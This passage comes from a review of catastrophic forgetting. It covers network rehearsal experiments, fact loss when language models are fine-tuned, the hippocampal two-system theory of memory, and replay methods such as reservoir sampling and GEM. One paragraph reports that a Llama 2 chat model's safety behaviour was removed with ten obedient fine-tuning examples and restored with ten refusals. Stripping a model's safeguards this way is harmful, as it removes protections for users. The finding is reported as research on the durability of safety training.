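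To imitate this, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a network in five overlapping stages. The twos, threes, fours and fives gradually replaced the ones, and the last stage contained no ones. Each new set slightly worsened performance on the ones at first, but the network soon recovered. They then continued the last stage, and after 35 passes and 2,730 training trials without a ones problem, the network still got 91% of the ones right. The abrupt switch had therefore caused much of the damage in the original experiment, and a network could keep old material for some time after practice on it stopped.

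The objection doesn't work against Ratcliff, because recognition experiments with people do present unrelated items in strict sequence, quickly enough to leave little chance for rehearsal. Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted this and thought that networks trained in the usual way probably could not account for that kind of memory. It is also the kind closest to episodic memory.

They also warned against generalizing from toy problems, including their own. Network size alone made little difference in the range they tried (13, 25 and 50 hidden units). Prior knowledge was a more serious difference between the networks and the volunteers. People who learn word pairs in a laboratory already know a language, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network started from random weights.

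Hetherington later tested how much this matters, in work that French summarised. He first trained networks on a large body of items of the same type as those in the sequential task, then measured savings as before. The prior training gave new items less overlapping codes, which nearly eliminated interference. Prior training can also reduce the error on new items. A network that has learned the regularities of English spelling will often pronounce a new word almost correctly at the first attempt, which leaves little error to correct. These regularities don't help with arbitrary pairings, such as "dax" with "regal".

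Modern deep networks benefit from prior training as well. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks forgot significantly less than randomly initialized ones, and that their resistance increased with scale. The internal codes for different classes also became closer to perpendicular as scale increased, which fits Hetherington's explanation. Much of the earlier research on deep networks, including the rotated-digit experiment of 2017, used small networks without pretraining, so those forgetting scores are probably a poor guide to how much a large pretrained model would forget.

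### What fine-tuning damages in language models

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a task, a style or new information. Language models start fine-tuning with far more prior knowledge than Hetherington's networks had, but they still forget, as Lin and colleagues' trivia experiment showed.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured the loss of facts under more controlled conditions. To establish what the model knew, they asked it each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was never right, and discarded the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia, such as the capitals of states and the languages of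 books, and tested it on other known facts that they had held out of training.

A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters went through two stages in training. In the first pass or two, it learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the held-out ones fell by about 15 points before levelling off once it had finished learning the new facts.

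Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training without unknown facts to see whether the fall came from the new facts or from fine-tuning in general. They also tried updating only some of the weights. Attention layers carry information between parts of a text. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and appear to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Facts in the training | Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training | Known facts held out |
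|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown | All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown | Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Known and unknown | Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Known only | All | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

So a model can learn a question format with hardly any loss of facts, but it forgets more when it also learns new facts. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same trends in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Practising 8,000 old facts did not protect the others, even though old facts made up half of the training examples. This is some reason for caution about rehearsal with a small sample.

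The 15-point loss is much smaller than the 89% fall that Lin and colleagues measured, although the models were of similar size. The experiments differed in their tests, training data and training schedules, and Lin and colleagues trained their model on the new facts in sequence, without mixing in old ones. There is no single figure for how much a language model forgets, just as there was none for McCloskey and Cohen's network.

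Forgetting is milder with ordinary fine-tuning data, which contains facts only incidentally. Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with model answers. On a test of instruction following, the share of its answers that a judge model preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. Accuracy on held-out facts finished 7.4 points below the highest value in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below where the model had started, because early fine-tuning had made the model better at stating what it knew. The net loss from fine-tuning was therefore 2.6 points.

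Damage to reasoning is harder to establish, because most tests of reasoning also require a particular form of answer. Ren, Deng and colleagues' model drifted away from answering multiple-choice questions with a letter, so it would do badly on a test that accepts only letters even if it reasoned as well as before. It would still have become worse at following instructions, since someone who asked for a letter would not get one.

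Safety behaviour can disappear after very little training. Zheng and colleagues removed it from a Llama 2 chat model with ten examples of obedience, then restored it with ten refusals. The quick recovery might mean that the safety training had survived underneath, or, because refusing is one general habit, ten examples might be enough to teach it afresh. Telling these possibilities apart would require giving the same ten refusals to a comparable model that had never had safety training. In either case, anyone who deploys a fine-tuned model can infer little about its safety from a good safety score before fine-tuning.

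Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people gives much better evidence that knowledge survived than the savings measure does. Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained their network on the same sums they tested, so they could only compare learning speeds, and arithmetic is regular enough that practice on one sum may help with another. Zheng and colleagues tested their model on questions they had left out of the retraining, and a model can't infer one invented person's birthplace from another's.

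The loss of task alignment that Zheng and colleagues blamed can't fully explain the results of Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. Their model practised the question format on known facts throughout and still lost many of the facts it wasn't practising. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have become harder to recall without being erased.

### Three explanations of factual forgetting

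Kaplan and colleagues then compared three explanations of why new facts damage old ones. The first is a change in answering habits. Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, even those about unfamiliar things, so it may learn to guess. If that were the cause, unknown facts of any kind should do similar damage. The second is that the model has limited room, and new facts push out old ones. In that case the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. The third is overlap, which predicts damage mainly to facts about things that the model represents in a similar way.

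To separate these, they invented places and taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which real country each was in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training was otherwise identical, and the number of new places ranged from a thousand to a million. In every condition the model learned all the new facts and still correctly recalled at least 90% of the known facts in its training.

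The difference in forgetting was very large. A million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak, while identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points at any scale. Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, using the cosine of the angle between them. Then they trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind:

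| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting increases step by step with a similarity that existed before training began. This graded result is the study's best evidence that overlap causes forgetting, because the two extremes alone would leave open the possibility that identifiers are unusual in some other way.

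Changes inside the model are consistent with this. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the middle-layer representations of held-out entities rotated during training, using one minus the cosine. The figure rose to about 5% in the first pass, whether the model was learning identifiers or realistic names. It then stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11% with realistic names.

They could prevent the additional change with self-distillation, a method that penalises the model for changing its outputs. A frozen copy of the model provides a set of probabilities for each next token, and the training loss becomes

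L = L_task + λ L_distill

where L_task is the usual loss on the training examples, L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the Wikipedia facts, this reduced the loss of held-out knowledge from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. With realistic place names, it also kept the change in representations near 5%. Penalising movement of the weights themselves worked much less well. At a matched strength, forgetting of the held-out facts stayed near 10 points, and a stronger penalty reduced it only by impairing the learning of new facts. The damage evidently depends on which way the weights move more than on how far.

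Kaplan and colleagues conclude that overlap is a main driver of the forgetting, and they are probably right for facts of this sort. Their case against the other explanations is narrower. Picking one of roughly 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits of information, so a million new facts amount to about 8 million bits, which probably didn't fill a model with 1.5 billion weights. The experiment shows that this forgetting can happen before a network is full, but it doesn't show what happens once it is. Networks do fill up, as the overtrained 6-million-parameter model of Marek and colleagues shows.

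The experiment also doesn't rule out every version of the answering-habit explanation. It counts against a habit of guessing that spreads equally to all questions. But a model could learn to guess about places with ordinary-looking names without changing its other answers, since identifiers are easy to tell apart from names. This habit would also spread by similarity and produce much the same pattern. Kaplan and colleagues say that the explanations are compatible.

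They also offer a mathematical account, which treats the model as an associative memory like the one Palit and colleagues used. The disturbances from the individual new facts add up like random steps, and the approximate probability of forgetting an old fact is

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) )

Here g is a decreasing function, m is the model's margin for the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in a representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. A model with a large margin and wide representations should therefore forget less, and adding more facts should cause more forgetting when the overlap is high.

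The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it can fail when both the number of facts and the overlap change. If a million identifiers have an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, S is at least 200,000 for an average city, because the mean of the squares can't be less than the square of the mean. For 10,000 realistic names, S can't exceed 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and much of the measured similarity may be common to everything the model reads and do little harm to particular facts. The raw cosine can't yet be used in the formula to forecast damage.

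Real fine-tuning data is mostly about people, places and products with ordinary names, so it resembles the harmful condition more than the harmless one. Renaming everything with random identifiers would be a poor remedy. "Bergadena" interferes with Milan because the model already treats it as something like a city, but that resemblance would also let the model make sensible predictions about it. This is the same trade-off between interference and generalisation that French described.

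### What such experiments can show about the largest models

The largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 8 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers publish little about how they train them. Outsiders usually don't know what a model learned at each stage, how much old data the developer mixed into later stages, or how many versions the developer abandoned because they had forgotten too much. Without the intermediate versions, they can't fill in a table of accuracies after each stage. If a released model still knows a great deal after many rounds of training, they can't tell from the finished model whether it suffers little interference or its developer worked hard to contain it.

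The same mechanism should operate in larger models, because any network that learns by gradient descent and stores old and new learning in the same weights can interfere with itself. Ramasesh and colleagues' results suggest that bigger pretrained models forget less. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a plausible reason, if larger models have wider representations and make more confident predictions about what they have already learned. But the evidence for this trend comes from models that are small by current standards, and a larger model may also have to learn more new material. The figures of 15 points, 39 points and 89% are therefore not reliable estimates for a model a hundred times the size.

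Outsiders can still test some closed models for forgetting. Where a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer could find out which facts the model knows, train it on new ones, and ask about the old ones again. Kaplan and colleagues' basic experiment requires only questions and answers. But the customer would not see the gradients or internal representations, and might not know which weights the service had changed, so they could easily measure a loss of knowledge but would have trouble explaining it.

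## Evidence from brains: the hippocampus and the theory of two learning systems

In McCloskey and Cohen's comparison, people still remembered about half of their first word list at a stage when the network had lost nearly all of it. The best-known explanation of how brains avoid such losses developed from research on people with damage to the hippocampus.

### What hippocampal damage takes away

In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, H.M., after Scoville had removed large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain. H.M. kept his intelligence, and his memories of the more distant past seemed normal. But he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation and had profound difficulty remembering anything that happened after it. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995),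 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly built a theory of memory around this pattern.

Patients with hippocampal damage can still pick up a skill or a regularity over many examples, but they can't quickly record which things occurred together. With practice, they get better at tracing a figure that they see only in a mirror. After studying a set of examples, they can judge as well as other people whether new items follow the same pattern. But they do very badly at learning arbitrary combinations, such as pairs of unrelated words, and they also struggle to learn new facts.

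Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before an injury. It is temporally graded when it affects recent memories more than old ones, and in some severe cases the gradient covers 15 years or more. This gradient is hard to measure in people because researchers rarely know when someone learned something. In 1975 Larry Squire and Pamela Slater devised a test about television shows that ran for a single season, since anyone who knows such a show probably learned about it that year. Squire and Neal Cohen later gave the test to depressed patients before and after electroconvulsive treatment, which strongly affects synapses (the connections between neurons) in the hippocampus. The treatment harmed memory for recent shows more than for older ones. McClelland and colleagues warn that depression may have kept the patients from storing the recent shows properly, and that the treatment may have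 affected more than the hippocampus.

In animal experiments, the researcher decides when each animal learns something and when it loses its hippocampus. Gordon Winocur exposed rats to another rat that had eaten a particular food, then tested whether they chose that food themselves. Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats shocks paired with tones in a chamber, and later measured whether they froze when returned to it. In both experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of the experience performed at chance, and rats that lost it later did much better. Stuart Zola-Morgan and Squire found a similar pattern in monkeys that had learned which object in each of 20 pairs brought a reward. Removing the hippocampus severely impaired the monkeys' memory of what they had learned two or four weeks earlier, but not of what they had learned before that.

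The operated animals did better with older memories, so something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger between the experience and the operation. This result is the main evidence for consolidation. It rules out a simple alternative, in which the brain makes two copies of each memory at the start, one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and one elsewhere that fades slowly. An animal without a hippocampus would then depend on the slowly fading copy, and since that copy could only fade, the animal would do worse the older the memory was.

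The transfer may never be complete. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that people always need the hippocampus to recall an event in vivid detail, and that damage to it spares mostly general knowledge and the gist of old events.

### Why a brain might need two systems

Consolidation seems to end in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which handles perception, language and much of reasoning. It is odd that the neocortex takes weeks or years to acquire a memory it can hold for life. McClelland and colleagues explained this delay using the behaviour of artificial neural networks.

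Their argument begins with the claim that a network must learn slowly to discover the structure that many experiences share. The simplest case is learning an average. Let w be the current estimate, x the latest observation and η the learning rate:

w ← w + η(x − w)

After many independent observations, the estimate w varies around the true average with a standard deviation of σ√(η/(2 − η)), where σ is the standard deviation of the observations. Suppose an animal is learning how much fruit a certain kind of tree bears, and the true average is 100 with a standard deviation of 30. If η is 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 17, because it mostly reflects the last few trees. If η is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 2. The estimate stays this close to the true average only if the animal meets good and poor trees in a mixed order. If it spends a season among poor trees, even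 the slow estimate drifts towards their lower average.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*, give another reason for slow learning, which applies to networks with many layers. The best value of each weight depends on all the others, so the signals for changing any one weight are weak and noisy until experience has organised the rest of the network.

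However, an animal also has to learn from single experiences. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an encounter with a lion at a watering hole, after which the animal should avoid the place. A slow learner can't do this. If one tree bears 200 fruit, an estimate of 100 rises by 50 when η is 0.5 but only by 1 when η is 0.01.

The remaining claim is that a single network can't get both benefits by learning slowly most of the time and quickly when something important happens. McClelland and colleagues tested this with a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Given a thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it produced everything that completed the statement, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". They first trained it on four plants and four animals. The birds in this set flew and the fish swam. Then they added the penguin, a bird that swims and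 doesn't fly.

Focused training presented only the penguin facts until the network learned them. This happened quickly, but the network got much worse at recalling facts about the other animals. Interleaved training mixed the penguin facts with the original ones. The network took longer to learn about penguins but lost almost none of its earlier knowledge. Interference was likely because the penguin resembles the robin but needs a different answer.

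McClelland and colleagues concluded that the brain needs a fast learning system alongside the slow one. In their complementary learning systems theory, an experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and the hippocampus immediately stores a compressed version by making large changes to its own synapses. The hippocampus later reactivates this stored pattern during recall, rest or sleep. Each reactivation restores the original activity in the neocortex and slightly changes the synapses there. Because these reactivations are mixed with other experiences, the neocortex gets the interleaved training it needs.

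The theory also explains how a memory of an event can turn into plain knowledge. Someone at a grandfather's 70th birthday party might have watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. If the brain reinstates Armstrong's words many times in different settings, the small changes in the neocortex accumulate for the words, which are always present, but not for the party. The person ends up knowing what Armstrong said without remembering where they heard it. If the brain regularly reinstates the party along with the words, the neocortex can learn both.

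In this theory, the neocortex protects its old knowledge by learning slowly, and the hippocampus compensates by learning quickly. The amnesia data fit this account, since patients who lose the hippocampus have trouble learning new things but keep most of what they knew, and new experiences don't overwrite their vocabulary and childhood memories. The brain evidence therefore supports a separate store mainly as a way of learning quickly, and only indirectly as a way of preventing interference.

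### Pattern separation and pattern completion

A fast store is also prone to interference, because it makes large changes to its synapses for every experience. In the theory, pattern separation reduces this interference by giving similar experiences dissimilar codes. In a simplified example, a neuron fires only when 20 particular features of a situation are all present. If two situations share 90% of their features, a neuron that fires in one has about a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of firing in the other. Strict conditions like this make similar inputs activate mostly different neurons. They also make the code sparse, meaning that only a small share of the neurons is active at any time.

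Kumaran and colleagues attribute pattern separation mainly to the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus that helps select a distinct pattern of activity in the next region, CA3. The best evidence comes from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. McClelland and colleagues describe recordings from rats in a maze with eight arms. A typical CA3 neuron was highly selective, while a typical neuron in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies most of the input to the hippocampus, was much less so. A far smaller percentage of neurons were active at any moment in the hippocampus than in the entorhinal cortex. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* reviews other recordings, in which distinct sets of CA3 cells respond even in two very similar enclosures. In CA1, the region after CA3, the sets overlap more when the enclosures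 are more alike.

Pattern completion retrieves a whole memory from part of it. CA3 neurons have many connections to one another, and storing an experience strengthens the connections among the neurons active at the time. If the animal later sees the watering hole, some of those neurons become active and excite the rest, including the ones that stand for the lion. In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues tested this in mice that lacked a receptor needed for strengthening synapses in CA3. The mice could find a hidden platform when all the usual landmarks were visible but had trouble when most were missing.

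The two functions conflict. When a cue differs slightly from a stored experience, the hippocampus has to treat it as either a fragment of the old experience or the start of a new one. Marcos (2026), in *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, found that the level of inhibition in the dentate gyrus shifts this balance. When mice had less inhibition while learning overlapping experiences, they later told the experiences apart better, but their memories were more open to interference. A computational model predicted that this would matter most when there was a lot to remember. More inhibition made memories stable but similar experiences indistinguishable. A separate store therefore still faces the conflict between stability and plasticity, at least when it consists of neurons that share synapses.

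### Evidence that the hippocampus replays experiences

Most of the evidence for replay comes from rodents. When a rat rests or sleeps after running through a maze, its place cells often fire again in the order of the route it took. This replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronised activity in the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues report that replay is about 20 times faster than the original experience. At that speed, successive cells fire close enough together to strengthen the synapses between them, and the hippocampus can replay one event many times in a single sleep.

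The theory requires replay to reach the neocortex. Ripples coincide with changes in neocortical activity. Recordings have also found matching replay in the deep layers of the entorhinal cortex, which receive hippocampal output, and in more distant parts of the neocortex. Rats consolidate memories less well when experimenters disrupt their ripples, which is causal evidence that ripples contribute to consolidation.

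van de Ven (2026), in *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, describes a more specific experiment. The researchers identified groups of hippocampal neurons that fired together while mice explored an enclosure. The amount of replay a group's pattern received afterwards predicted how well the pattern reappeared later. They then used light to silence hippocampal neurons during ripples. This impaired the reappearance of patterns from new enclosures, and the effect differed significantly from the effect on patterns from familiar ones. So replay stabilises new memories. But these patterns were in the hippocampus itself, and stabilising a memory there is different from teaching it to the neocortex.

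The evidence is thinnest for interleaving, the part of the theory most relevant to catastrophic interference. Experiments that disrupt ripples show that new memories need replay. To show that replay also protects old knowledge, an experimenter would have to block only the replay of older experiences while an animal learns something new, and then find that the animal's earlier knowledge was damaged. Kumaran and colleagues say it is still an open question which memories the brain mixes with a new one. It might replay other recent experiences, or only related ones. Instead of replaying stored experiences, it might also generate activity that fits what the neocortex has already learned, much as Marek and colleagues' language model generated its own examples of old exercises.

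Replay sometimes differs from the original experience. Rats replay routes to rewards more often than other routes. They also join pieces of different journeys into shortcuts they have never taken, and replay paths through places they have seen but not visited. Kumaran and colleagues think biased replay is useful because it lets rare but important events influence the neocortex more than their frequency alone would allow. Without it, one encounter with a lion among hundreds of harmless visits to a watering hole would barely affect what the neocortex learns.

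### Faster learning and earlier generalisation

By 2016 two sets of findings had challenged the original theory, one of them about how fast the neocortex learns. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats to associate flavours of food with places in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout, they learned new pairs in a single trial and still remembered them if they lost the hippocampus two days later. The theory had led people to expect that such memories would take weeks to become independent of the hippocampus.

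McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, answered by reusing the network from the penguin simulation. The network quickly learned new facts that fitted what it had already learned, with little harm to that earlier learning, even without interleaving. Only facts that conflicted with its earlier learning caused catastrophic interference when it learned them quickly. On this view, the neocortex can learn quickly when existing knowledge leaves little to change, and the hippocampus matters most when something is arbitrary or surprising. This narrows the case for a fast store, but the rats still needed the hippocampus, because those that lost it within hours of learning the new pairs forgot them.

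The other challenge was that the hippocampus generalises. In the original theory, it stores separate episodes and the neocortex finds what they have in common. Kumaran and colleagues now allow for some generalisation during recall. Suppose someone has seen Anna with Ben and, on another day, Ben with Clara. Thinking of Anna retrieves the first episode, the Ben in that episode retrieves the second, and the person can guess that Anna and Clara are connected. Neither episode contains this connection, and the brain can keep the two entirely separate until someone asks about it. This gives some biological support to the claim that stored experiences let a learner use what it has learned flexibly.

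*A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* places a small version of the two systems inside the hippocampus. The model has two routes to CA1. One runs through the dentate gyrus and CA3, with sparse connections and a learning rate of 0.02 in most simulations. The other comes directly from the entorhinal cortex, with overlapping codes and a learning rate of 0.002. The modellers trained it on 15 imaginary satellites in three categories. Each satellite shared most of its features with others in its category, and some also had a unique feature. With only the direct route, the model couldn't recall any of the unique features. With only the route through the dentate gyrus, it recalled them slightly better than the intact model did. The direct route was better at recognising what the members of a category had in common and applying this to new satellites.

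These simulations offer a possible explanation for conflicting findings on amnesia. McClelland and colleagues cited experiments in which patients with hippocampal damage learned the structure of a category as well as people without it, but later studies of category learning tend to find partial deficits. If the hippocampus contains its own system for learning regularities within minutes or hours, losing that system should impair such learning without abolishing it. The model can't establish that this explanation is correct, because its designers built the two routes to have different properties, and differences between the tasks could also explain the mixed results.

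In Brain Inspired's *BI 120 James Fitzgerald, Andrew Saxe, Weinan Sun* (2021), the three researchers discuss a theory that the brain consolidates memories to make neocortical knowledge generalise well. How much it should consolidate depends on how noisy and variable the environment is, because a network trained closely on noisy episodes also learns the noise. If the theory is right, the brain may be correct to leave an experience that is mostly chance details in the hippocampus, where the animal can still recall it.

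### Could a single system do the job?

Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, reject the claim that one network can't do both jobs. They think the early networks failed because they were too small. To test this, they trained networks on ten random inputs, each with a target B:

B = (1 − noise) · f(A) + noise · ε

A is the input, f is a rule that applies to all items, and ε is a random part specific to each item. When the noise is 0, the network only has to learn the rule, and when the noise is 1, every item is an arbitrary episode. After learning these targets, the network had to learn new targets for the same inputs. The simulations compared networks with 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times as many hidden units as they needed to memorise the data, and each was run 100 times. The two larger sizes were significantly better at learning both episodes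 and rules, and at retaining both after the new training.

This undermines the idea that memorising episodes necessarily spoils the learning of rules. The result on forgetting is weaker. Unlike McCloskey and Cohen, Hewson and colleagues don't describe an input indicating which set of targets is being tested. Without one, a network has to give a single answer to each input, so it can't exactly match both the old and new targets when they differ. A larger network's retention score can only show that its answers stayed closer to the old targets than a smaller network's did. Larger networks also still forget, as Kaplan and colleagues found with a language model that probably had plenty of unused capacity.

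The experiment also doesn't address learning from a single experience. Hewson and colleagues stopped training when the error had barely fallen over 5,000 passes through the data, but an animal can't repeat an encounter with a lion thousands of times to learn from it. A single large system might learn both episodes and rules gradually and still need help to learn either from one experience.

Alternatively, the neocortex may have its own protection against interference, which simple artificial networks lack. A neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, branches that can respond and change separately, whereas an artificial unit just adds up its inputs. Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan found that different movement tasks activated different dendritic branches of the same type of neuron in the motor cortex of mice. According to *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic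 Rewiring*, mice could still learn a new task when a drug disrupted this separation, but they got worse at a task they had learned earlier. This loss resembles catastrophic interference and suggests that the neocortex itself helps prevent it. Michalowski (2024), in *Finding some stability in adaptable brains*, describes a related finding that a single neuron can have stable synapses on one set of dendrites and changeable ones on another.

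In 2026 Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues turned this into a working model in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*. They simulated neurons with several dendritic branches each. Depending on the context, inhibitory neurons allowed some branches to change and protected the rest. A memory in this model is an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. One neuron could belong to several assemblies through different branches, so new memories could overlap with old ones without erasing them. According to SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), the network could also recall an assembly from partial input and use sounds to distinguish images that looked the same.

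The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that experiments still have to confirm the mechanism. The model also requires the right context signal to reach the right branches, which is difficult when one situation gradually becomes another. Still, the model and the mouse experiment together make it less likely that the hippocampus is the brain's only defence against interference. They don't change the evidence from amnesia, which shows that people without a hippocampus can't remember what happened that morning, even if the dendrites in their neocortex are intact.

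### Do people forget temporarily?

Replay in artificial networks poses a further challenge. When a network starts a new task while still training on an old one, its performance on the old task usually drops and then recovers. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), which named this dip the stability gap, suggests that such networks may learn in a fundamentally different way from brains. Experimenters had missed the dip because they usually tested networks only at the end of each task.

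In November 2026, researchers in Groningen and Leuven began studying whether people, like neural networks, have a stability gap. The University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) compares a neural network to a student who starts learning Spanish while still taking refresher lessons in French. Because of the refresher lessons, the student should eventually know both languages. But if people resemble the networks, the student's French should get worse for a while before it recovers.

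In a lecture in March, van de Ven outlined an experiment to look for a similar short dip in people. Volunteers would learn one task, then practise it together with a second, and researchers would test them on the first task early and late in the joint practice. Most memory experiments would miss a short dip, for the same reason researchers missed it in networks.

The result would bear on complementary learning systems theory, which holds that interleaving keeps new learning from disrupting the neocortex. A dip in people would suggest that interleaving in the brain works much as it does in networks, by repairing damage after it happens. If people showed no dip, interleaving would probably be only part of the explanation, and protected dendrites would be one candidate for the rest. Slow neocortical learning could also hide a dip, however, so finding none would not be conclusive.

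### What the brain can and can't prove about machines

Brains show that a system with a fast store and a slow learner can keep learning for a lifetime, so the design is worth trying in machines. This doesn't show that machines need it, because evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. A brain can't keep an exact copy of everything it has experienced or start learning again from scratch with old and new material mixed together, whereas a company can do both with a language model, though retraining is expensive.

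Some of the reasons for consolidation are also specific to brains. Kumaran and colleagues say that a hippocampus alone is not enough because its capacity is limited and it generalises poorly. A computer's storage is cheap and keeps similar entries separate, and the network can generalise. A machine might therefore keep far more in its store, and for far longer, than a brain keeps in its hippocampus.

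The brain evidence and the network evidence are also less independent than they look. McClelland and colleagues took the idea of catastrophic interference from experiments on artificial networks, including McCloskey and Cohen's, rather than from observations of the neocortex, and used it to explain why the brain has two learning systems. Citing the brain as evidence that artificial networks need a second system is therefore partly circular. The independent evidence comes from amnesia, neural recordings and the effects of disrupting replay. It shows that the brain divides learning between a fast system and a slow one, but it is much weaker evidence that interference is the reason.

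A language model with fixed weights and no memory store is in some ways like H.M. It knows a great deal about the past and can follow a conversation, but it remembers nothing of that conversation the next day. The analogy supports adding an episodic memory, because patients who lose the hippocampus lose the ability to learn particular things quickly. It also suggests a test of whether a machine consolidates its experiences. An engineer can delete the store at different times after an experience, as Kim and Fanselow removed the hippocampus at different times, and measure what the system still knows. If the weights are learning from the store, older experiences should survive the deletion better than recent ones.

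## Experiments that store old examples and train on them again

Early researchers called replay "rehearsal." Ratcliff tried a simple version in 1990, in which the network rehearsed only the last few items it had studied, with limited success. In 1995 Anthony Robins got much better results from a method he called sweep rehearsal. On every pass, the network trained on the new item together with a few old ones, picked at random each time. No old item received much practice, but over many passes the rehearsal covered all of them.

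Sweep rehearsal needs access to everything the network has learned. Robins proposed pseudorehearsal for when the old examples are gone. It gives the trained network random inputs, records its outputs, and then trains the network on these pairs along with the new item. Training the network to keep its outputs for many random inputs limits how much its outputs for other inputs change. This worked well in small networks with simple inputs. It is less promising for photographs, because random pixels look like static, and a network can keep the same outputs for static but still forget how to respond to pictures of cats. Later researchers trained a second network to generate realistic inputs. A language model can write its own replacements for the old examples, as Marek and colleagues' model did.

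### Filling and using a replay buffer

Most modern replay systems store a limited number of real examples in a replay buffer. Reservoir sampling is a common rule for choosing them. A buffer with m places takes the first m examples. After that, the nth example to arrive enters with probability m/n and replaces a stored example picked at random. Every example seen so far is then equally likely to be in the buffer. To see why, suppose this holds after n examples, so that each is in the buffer with probability m/n. When the next one arrives, any given stored example is replaced with probability m/(n+1) × 1/m = 1/(n+1). Each earlier example is therefore in the buffer with probability m/n × n/(n+1) = m/(n+1), the same as the new example.

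A small random sample can miss whole classes. If a buffer has 85 places and there are 85 equally common classes, about 37% of the classes will have no example in it. A ring buffer prevents this by reserving places for the most recent examples of each class, but the places for classes that have not yet appeared stay empty.

A typical system fills each training batch with equal numbers of new and stored examples and minimises L_new + λL_stored, where λ sets the weight of the stored examples. Some systems replay far less often, and others store more than the examples. Dark experience replay (*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, NeurIPS 2020), for instance, also stores the network's past predictions for each example and trains the network to stay close to them. This resembles Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, but uses recorded outputs instead of a frozen copy of the model.

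### Gradient Episodic Memory

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used stored examples as constraints in their 2017 method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). To learn an example (x, y) from task t, GEM tries to solve

minimise L(θ; x, y) subject to L(θ; Mₖ) ≤ L(θₜ₋₁; Mₖ) for every k < t

where Mₖ holds the stored examples of task k and θₜ₋₁ is the set of weights at the end of the previous task. If no single step raises any of the old losses, the constraints hold without anyone having to keep the old weights. For small steps, this comes down to a condition on inner products with the old tasks' gradients gₖ, and GEM replaces the new gradient g with the closest one that satisfies it:

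minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every k < t

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. It has one variable for every weight in the network, about 1.1 million in one of their experiments. An equivalent problem, the dual, has only one variable for each old task:

minimise ½vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0

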